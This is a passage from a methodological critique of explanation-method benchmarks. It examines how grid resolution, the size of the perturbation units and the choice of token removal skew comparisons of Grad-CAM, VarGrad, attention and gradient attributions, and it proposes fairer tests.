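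The perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60 when the test uses the exact outline, and VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. But Grad-CAM still leads clearly on Swin-B and MaxViT-S, so the boxes don't fully explain its advantage there. A coarse grid doesn't guarantee success, since EfficientViT also ends with a 7 by 7 grid and Grad-CAM does no better than a random point on the B2 version. A fixed blob in the centre of every image would be a useful additional baseline, because it should beat a random point without using the model.

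The outline test can be unfair to coarse maps. If an object 16 pixels wide and high lies inside one 32-pixel cell, a map that gives every pixel in the cell the same score can put at most a quarter of that cell's score on the object. To separate the effects of resolution and accuracy, researchers could average each pixel-level map over the same 7 by 7 grid of cells, enlarge it in the same way, and run both tests again.

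The benchmark's main faithfulness test may have used units that were too small. It altered 224 pixels at a time and checked whether the change in output matched those pixels' attribution scores. The results were close to zero for every method, with no significant difference between methods. In a 224-by-224 image, 224 scattered pixels are 0.4 per cent of the total, or about one for each 16-by-16 patch, so altering them may hardly affect the output. Altering whole patches would be a better test for a transformer, although it couldn't check detail inside a patch.

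### Comparisons that remain sound

It is safest to compare methods that explain the same model and score the same units. The AOPC then has the same limits for every method. Edin and colleagues found that normalization mostly preserved the rankings of methods in their experiments, but they caution that they didn't test enough models and datasets to rule out exceptions.

Attribution methods must also be compared using the same kind of token removal, because the kind used can change which method scores higher. Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting tokens with replacing them with tokens from other texts. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion, and the gradient had 83.7 per cent. With replacement, attention fell to 42.6 per cent, while the gradient barely changed, at 83.4 per cent.

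Attribution methods applied to the same model still can't be compared fairly if they score different units. The localization tables for DAVE, for example, rank pixel-level maps against enlarged patch-level ones. A fairer test would average all the maps over the same patches before comparing them, then separately compare the pixel-level methods on detail inside a patch.

Comparisons between models need more care. For text, researchers can use the same texts for every model, score and remove whole words, report results at several budgets, and include random baselines that also remove whole words. Normalizing the scores accounts for models that rely on different numbers of words. For images, researchers can remove the same regions from every model's input, whatever patches each model uses. The comparison of square patches, random cells and superpixels did this only for LIME. For its other maps,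 it removed each model's own units.
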